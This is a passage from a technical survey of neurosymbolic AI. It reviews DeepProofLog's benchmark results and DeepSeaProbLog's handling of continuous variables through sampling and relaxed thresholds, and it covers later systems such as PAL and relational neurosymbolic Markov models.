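Jiao and colleagues tested both variants on MNIST addition with a 24-hour limit. The other systems in the comparison include DeepSoftLog, which Maene and De Raedt published in 2023, and Scallop. DeepSoftLog is exact and uses possible worlds, while Scallop keeps only a few of the most likely proofs. The table gives the percentage of correct sums, with the training time in minutes in brackets. The accuracies of all the other systems except Scallop come from earlier papers.

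| System | N = 4 | N = 15 | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLay (exact) | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| DeepStochLog (exact) | 92.7 (141) | timeout | – | – | – |
| DeepSoftLog (exact) | 93.5 (880) | 77.1 (1,325) | timeout | – | – |
| DeepProofLog (exact) | 94.0 (25) | 80.8 (42) | 37.8 (106) | 23.2 (128) | 6.0 (469) |
| Scallop (approximate) | 92.3 (74) | timeout | – | – | – |
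| A-NeSI (approximate) | 92.6 (70) | 75.9 (917) | timeout | – | – |
| EXAL (approximate) | 91.8 (32) | 73.3 (145) | timeout | – | – |
| DeepProofLog (reinforcement learning) | 93.5 (26) | 76.9 (50) | 0.0 (283) | 0.0 (296) | 0.0 (865) |

The exact variant clearly performs best, but it uses a different program from DeepStochLog's. It starts with the units and passes a carry of 0 or 1 to the next place, so it considers 100 digit pairs per place and the work grows in proportion to the length. DeepStochLog's published program checks the total only after deriving both parts, so its table must hold every possible total for the remaining places. There are 19 possible totals for one place, 199 for two and about 200 trillion for 14, which probably explains the timeout at N = 15. DeepSoftLog, which also adds with carries, finished at that length despite its possible-worlds semantics.

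Even a low error rate in reading digits is enough to explain the low scores on very long numbers, so these scores do not show that the reasoning failed. A system must read all 200 digits correctly to add two 100-digit numbers, so a score of 37.8 per cent takes a classifier with about 99.5 per cent accuracy on single digits. The score of 6.0 per cent for N = 500 is less reliable, because the 10,000 MNIST test images make only ten problems of that length. Over five runs, it amounts to about three correct answers out of 50.

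At N = 100 and beyond, the reinforcement-learning variant also finished training within the time limit, but it never got a sum right. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of possible digit combinations.

### Knowledge graphs

The second set of experiments is closer to the intended use of reinforcement learning. It uses knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "A is the uncle of B". The task is to rank a missing fact above 200 randomly chosen false ones. The usual score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1.

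On Family, a graph of 3,007 people, DeepProofLog had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.986. RotatE, a purely neural method that represents facts geometrically, scored 0.968. On WN18RR, which contains 40,559 entries from a dictionary-like database of English words, DeepProofLog scored 0.834 and RotatE 0.833, while SBR, an older method that trains with logical rules, scored highest at 0.840. RotatE ranked the correct answer first in 78.7 per cent of cases on WN18RR, and DeepProofLog did so in 78.4 per cent.

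DeepProofLog starts from RotatE's output and learns an adjustment to it, so the near tie on WN18RR means that the logic added almost nothing to the ranking. Jiao and colleagues also ran the experiment with only one random seed, so a difference of 0.001 is impossible to interpret. DeepProofLog does add a readable proof for each answer, and it finds these proofs efficiently. On the Family test set, it evaluated 12,334 instances of rules and facts, while a method that lists the relevant instances in advance needed 181,095 for proofs three steps deep.

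DeepProofLog shares some of DeepStochLog's limits. Both always work on the leftmost unproved statement in a goal, even when another one would show sooner that the proof is bound to fail. To give exact answers, both also need a program with a manageable number of different goals, which the programmer has to find. Jiao and colleagues suggest automatic program rewriting as future work.

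## DeepSeaProbLog: reasoning with continuous quantities (2023)

DeepSeaProbLog extends DeepProbLog to continuous quantities, such as temperatures and positions. (The "Sea" stands for the letter C, as in "continuous".) DeepProbLog handles only finite sets of outcomes, so it can represent uncertainty about which of ten digits an image shows, but not about exactly where in the image the digit is. A programmer could divide the image into small cells and treat the position as a choice between them, but this multiplies the combinations the system has to consider. For example, two positions with 100 possible values each make 10,000 pairs.

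*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (De Smet, Marra and colleagues, 2023) lets a network represent a quantity as a probability distribution. Rules can then compare the uncertain quantity with a threshold or another uncertain quantity.

### The weather program

The following program, adapted from their introductory example, decides whether the weather is good:

```
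humid(Input)       ~ bernoulli(humidity_net(Input)).
temperature(Input) ~ normal(temperature_net(Input)).

good_weather(Input) :- temperature(Input) < 0,  humid(Input) =:= 1.
good_weather(Input) :- temperature(Input) > 15, humid(Input) =:= 0.
```

The first two lines are neural distributional facts, which give a random variable a distribution whose parameters come from a neural network. `humid` is 1 or 0, and a network supplies the probability of a 1. The temperature follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from a second network. Expressions such as `temperature(Input) < 0` are probabilistic comparison formulas, which are true or false depending on the values of the random variables. Under the two rules, the weather is good if it is humid and freezing, which means snow, or if it is dry and warmer than 15 degrees.

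Suppose the networks give a 0.3 probability of humidity and a temperature with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The temperature is below 0 with probability 0.023 and above 15 with probability 0.159. The probability of good weather is therefore

0.3 × 0.023 + 0.7 × 0.159 ≈ 0.12.

DeepSeaProbLog keeps DeepProbLog's possible-worlds semantics, but a world is now a choice of which comparisons are true. Its weight is the probability of drawing values that make exactly those comparisons true. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate comparisons can give the wrong weight, because several can involve the same variable. For example, a world in which the temperature is both below 0 and above 15 has weight zero, but multiplying would give 0.023 × 0.159.

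If a program has only finite variables, this definition gives the same probabilities as DeepProbLog. De Smet and colleagues proved that DeepProbLog is a special case of DeepSeaProbLog, so the new language also passes De Raedt's test for integration.

### Compile first, then sample

Computing a query's probability in this setting is called weighted model integration. It is the continuous counterpart of weighted model counting, with integrals over ranges of values as the weights. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) later generalised this integral into a definition of neurosymbolic inference, in which a logic function selects interpretations, a belief function weights them, and inference integrates the product of the two functions.

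A standard formula is enough for an integral over a single normal variable with a threshold, but many integrals over several variables have no usable formula. DeepSeaProbLog therefore approximates the integral with Sampo, an algorithm that Zuidberg Dos Martires, Dries and De Raedt presented in *Exact and Approximate Weighted Model Integration with Probability Density Functions* (2019).

Sampo first treats each comparison as an ordinary true-or-false fact and compiles the logic into an arithmetic circuit. It then fills in the exact probabilities of the discrete variables. Each comparison that involves a continuous variable becomes a test, written in square brackets, which is worth 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not. For the weather program, the circuit computes

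0.3 × [T < 0] + 0.7 × [T > 15].

Finally, Sampo draws temperatures from the normal distribution, evaluates the circuit for each one and averages the results. If 2 of 100 samples are below 0 and 16 are above 15, the estimate is (2 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.118.

The typical error with 100 samples is about 0.026, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Estimates from very few samples can be badly wrong. To illustrate the algorithm, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues used five samples to estimate the probability that a machine breaks down from heat. One sample happened to be 35.1 degrees, hot enough to break the machine for certain, and the estimate was 0.204, while the exact probability is below 0.03.

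Sampo compiles the circuit only once, and a graphics processor can evaluate many samples in parallel. However, the algorithm draws its samples without using the comparisons. If a query depends on a one-in-a-million event, most runs with 10,000 samples will miss the event. De Smet and colleagues call their sampling strategy "rather naive" and note that the more intricate alternatives could not yet provide the derivatives needed for training.

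### Learning across a threshold

To train the networks, DeepSeaProbLog must calculate how the query's probability changes with their outputs. The circuit gives exact derivatives for the discrete variables, as in DeepProbLog, but continuous variables raise two difficulties.

One obstacle is that no formula links a randomly drawn temperature to the mean and deviation that the network predicted. The reparametrisation trick supplies one. The system draws a number u from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and deviation 1, then calculates T = mean + deviation × u. With a predicted mean of 10, a deviation of 5 and a u of 0.8, the temperature is 10 + 5 × 0.8 = 14 degrees. Raising the predicted mean by one degree would raise the sample by one degree too.

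The other difficulty is the threshold. Warming a sample from 14 to 14.1 degrees leaves the test [T > 15] at 0, so the derivative is zero for practically every sample, even though a higher mean does make temperatures above 15 more likely. DeepSeaProbLog solves this by continuous relaxation. When it calculates derivatives, it replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

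1 / (1 + e^(−β(T − 15))).

The parameter β sets the steepness of the curve. The system still uses the hard threshold to calculate the probability itself.

Replacing the threshold biases the gradient. De Smet and colleagues proved that the bias disappears as β goes to infinity, under a mild condition on the comparisons. In practice, β must be finite, and both low and high values cause problems. In the weather example, the probability of a temperature above 15 rises by 0.048 for each degree added to the mean. With β = 0.1, the curve is so gradual that the estimated rise is only about 0.022. With β = 50, the bias is negligible, but only samples within about 0.1 degrees of the threshold have much effect. Roughly one sample in 100 falls that close, so a gradient based on 100 samples is very noisy. If the predicted temperature is far from the threshold, the gradient is almost zero.

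A programmer may therefore have to start with a low β and raise it during training. De Smet and colleagues acknowledge that a good schedule is hard to find and is another component to tune.

### Reading handwritten years

In the main experiment, each image contains a handwritten four-digit year, and its label gives the year but not where the digits are. One network predicts a distribution for the position of each digit. The system uses each distribution to fade out the rest of the image, and a second network classifies what remains. The program adds the rule that the four positions must run from left to right.

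De Smet and colleagues compared DeepSeaProbLog with Logic Tensor Networks and with a purely neural baseline that uses the same kind of position distributions and classifier but has no rules. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They can compare only single values, so they applied DeepSeaProbLog's ordering rule to the expected position of each digit, not to the whole distribution. The test years and their handwritten digits did not appear in training. The table gives the mean and standard error of ten runs, in per cent.

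| | DeepSeaProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Neural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years read correctly | 93.77 ± 0.57 | 76.50 ± 12.10 | 54.71 ± 14.33 |
| Box overlap | 17.69 ± 0.23 | 10.73 ± 1.69 | 6.26 ± 1.77 |

The large standard errors suggest that the other two methods worked well in some runs and failed completely in others. For example, eight runs at about 95 per cent and two near zero would give roughly the result for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepSeaProbLog's advantage may therefore come mostly from learning the task in every run.

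However, its box overlap is low. This measure is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The low score may be due more to the boxes' size than to their position. A box centred on a digit would score about 18 per cent if its width and height were 42 per cent of the true box's, and the label doesn't specify how large a digit is. The experiment shows that DeepSeaProbLog can find digits well enough to read them, but not that it can outline them.

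Every 100 training steps took about 25 seconds with DeepSeaProbLog and 15 with the neural baseline. The baseline made twice as many passes through the data, so both took roughly two hours in total. A constant β of 50 was good enough, probably because the program measures positions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a curve that steep is still fairly gradual.

These modest times are weak evidence of how long larger problems would take, because the task requires hardly any search. The label fixes all four digits, unlike the sums in MNIST addition, so each training query involves only one possible reading of the digits and a few comparisons between positions.

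### Weather, alarms and generated digits

The second experiment extends the weather program. One network recognises clouds and another humidity, using photographs of unrelated objects in place of pictures of the sky. A third predicts the temperature from 25 meteorological measurements. The only training label is the probability that somebody enjoys the weather. After training on 1,200 examples, the cloud and humidity networks reached accuracies of 95.2 and 99.0 per cent. The predicted mean temperatures had a mean squared error of 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4 degrees, even though the rules only compare the temperature with 0 and 15.

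But the labels were unusually informative because they were probabilities, such as 0.37. Real data would record only whether somebody enjoyed a particular day. De Smet and colleagues report that their dataset was too small for the system to learn from yes-or-no labels.

An additional experiment, based on the burglar alarm, used yes-or-no labels. Images of digits indicate whether there is a burglary or an earthquake, and a neighbour calls only if the alarm goes off and the neighbour is close enough to hear it. The system had to learn the two image classifiers and the distribution of the neighbour's position from 12,000 examples labelled only with whether the neighbour called. It learned the classifiers successfully. The position did not converge to its true value, because many positions give the same chance of hearing the alarm, but the system learned roughly the right chance.

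The third experiment generates images. Given a difference such as 5, the program finds the digit pairs that fit, from 5 − 0 to 9 − 4, and a network draws both digits. The network is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a few random variables and reconstruct them. Those variables are part of the logic program, so a user can pose new queries without retraining. For example, given a difference and an image of the right-hand digit, the system can draw the missing left-hand digit in the same handwriting. Training used 30,000 pairs of images, plus 256 labelled digits to stop the classifier from settling on a degenerate solution. De Smet and colleagues show examples of the generated digits but do not measure how often they are correct.

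### Compilation is still the bottleneck

DeepSeaProbLog lets programmers express more than DeepProbLog does, but it does not reduce the computation that inference requires. On problems without continuous variables, such as MNIST addition, it performs the same computation as DeepProbLog and so has no advantage. When a program includes continuous variables, it has to compile the logic and then evaluate the circuit for many samples. De Smet and colleagues write that computational tractability is the main limitation and that exact compilation prevents the system from scaling to larger problems.

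The DeepSeaProbLog paper considers the approaches of the two earlier successors to DeepProbLog. Approximate methods such as DPLA* bring complications when the probabilities come from a neural network, and DeepStochLog's derivation semantics makes inference simpler but the language less expressive. The paper therefore keeps exact compilation and leaves reducing the computation it requires to future research.

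### Later work on continuous variables

In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025), Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues also criticise the sampling. DeepSeaProbLog has to estimate a new integral for every training example, and its relaxed thresholds produce noisy gradients. Their alternative, PAL, represents probability densities as polynomials, which it can integrate exactly over regions with straight edges. It prepares the integral once and reuses it for every example. In one test, this took less than 10 seconds for 10,000 examples, while sampling took up to an hour.

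They also compared DeepSeaProbLog and PAL on predicting where pedestrians and vehicles on the Stanford campus would go next, given a map of areas they could not enter. DeepSeaProbLog's predicted distribution put about 49 per cent of its probability in forbidden areas in one scene and 36 per cent in the other. An ordinary network that predicts a mixture of normal distributions put about 20 and 15 per cent there, and PAL always put none. PAL also gave the true positions about four to six times the probability density that DeepSeaProbLog did.

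The comparison puts DeepSeaProbLog at a disadvantage. Its training objective rewards keeping probability inside the permitted region, which can pull the prediction away from the true position. The percentages also describe its distribution before it rejects invalid samples, so they measure how many samples it would reject, not how often its final answer would be invalid. PAL is also more specialised. It handles only linear constraints, the computation it needs depends heavily on the number of dimensions, and it is a neural network layer, not a programming language.

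De Raedt's group has worked on the problem of scale for sequences. In *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2024) describe earlier exact systems that can generate data, including DeepSeaProbLog, as "very limited in scalability". Their own models assume that each state in a sequence depends only on the previous one. The models use a particle filter, which keeps a set of sampled states and moves them forward one step at a time, so the system never has to compile the logic of the whole sequence at once. Within each step, it calculates the discrete part exactly and samples the continuous part.

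They tested this on a simple computer game in which a character moves around a grid. VAEL, an earlier system that combines an autoencoder with ProbLog, could not process a single ten-step sequence on a 3 × 3 grid within six hours. The new system completed a training step on a batch of sequences in about 0.25 seconds, on both 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 grids. On the larger grid, it put the character in the right place in 90 per cent of the images it generated, compared with 31 per cent for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

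In a second task, the systems had to predict whether enemies would kill the character. The transformer was more accurate under the training conditions, scoring 76 per cent against 64, but the new system did better in six of seven tests with larger grids, longer sequences or more enemies.

Continuous variables play only a small part in these experiments, because the characters move between grid cells and only the variables that encode the images are continuous. De Smet, Venturato and colleagues leave other uses of continuous variables, such as modelling physical systems, to future work.
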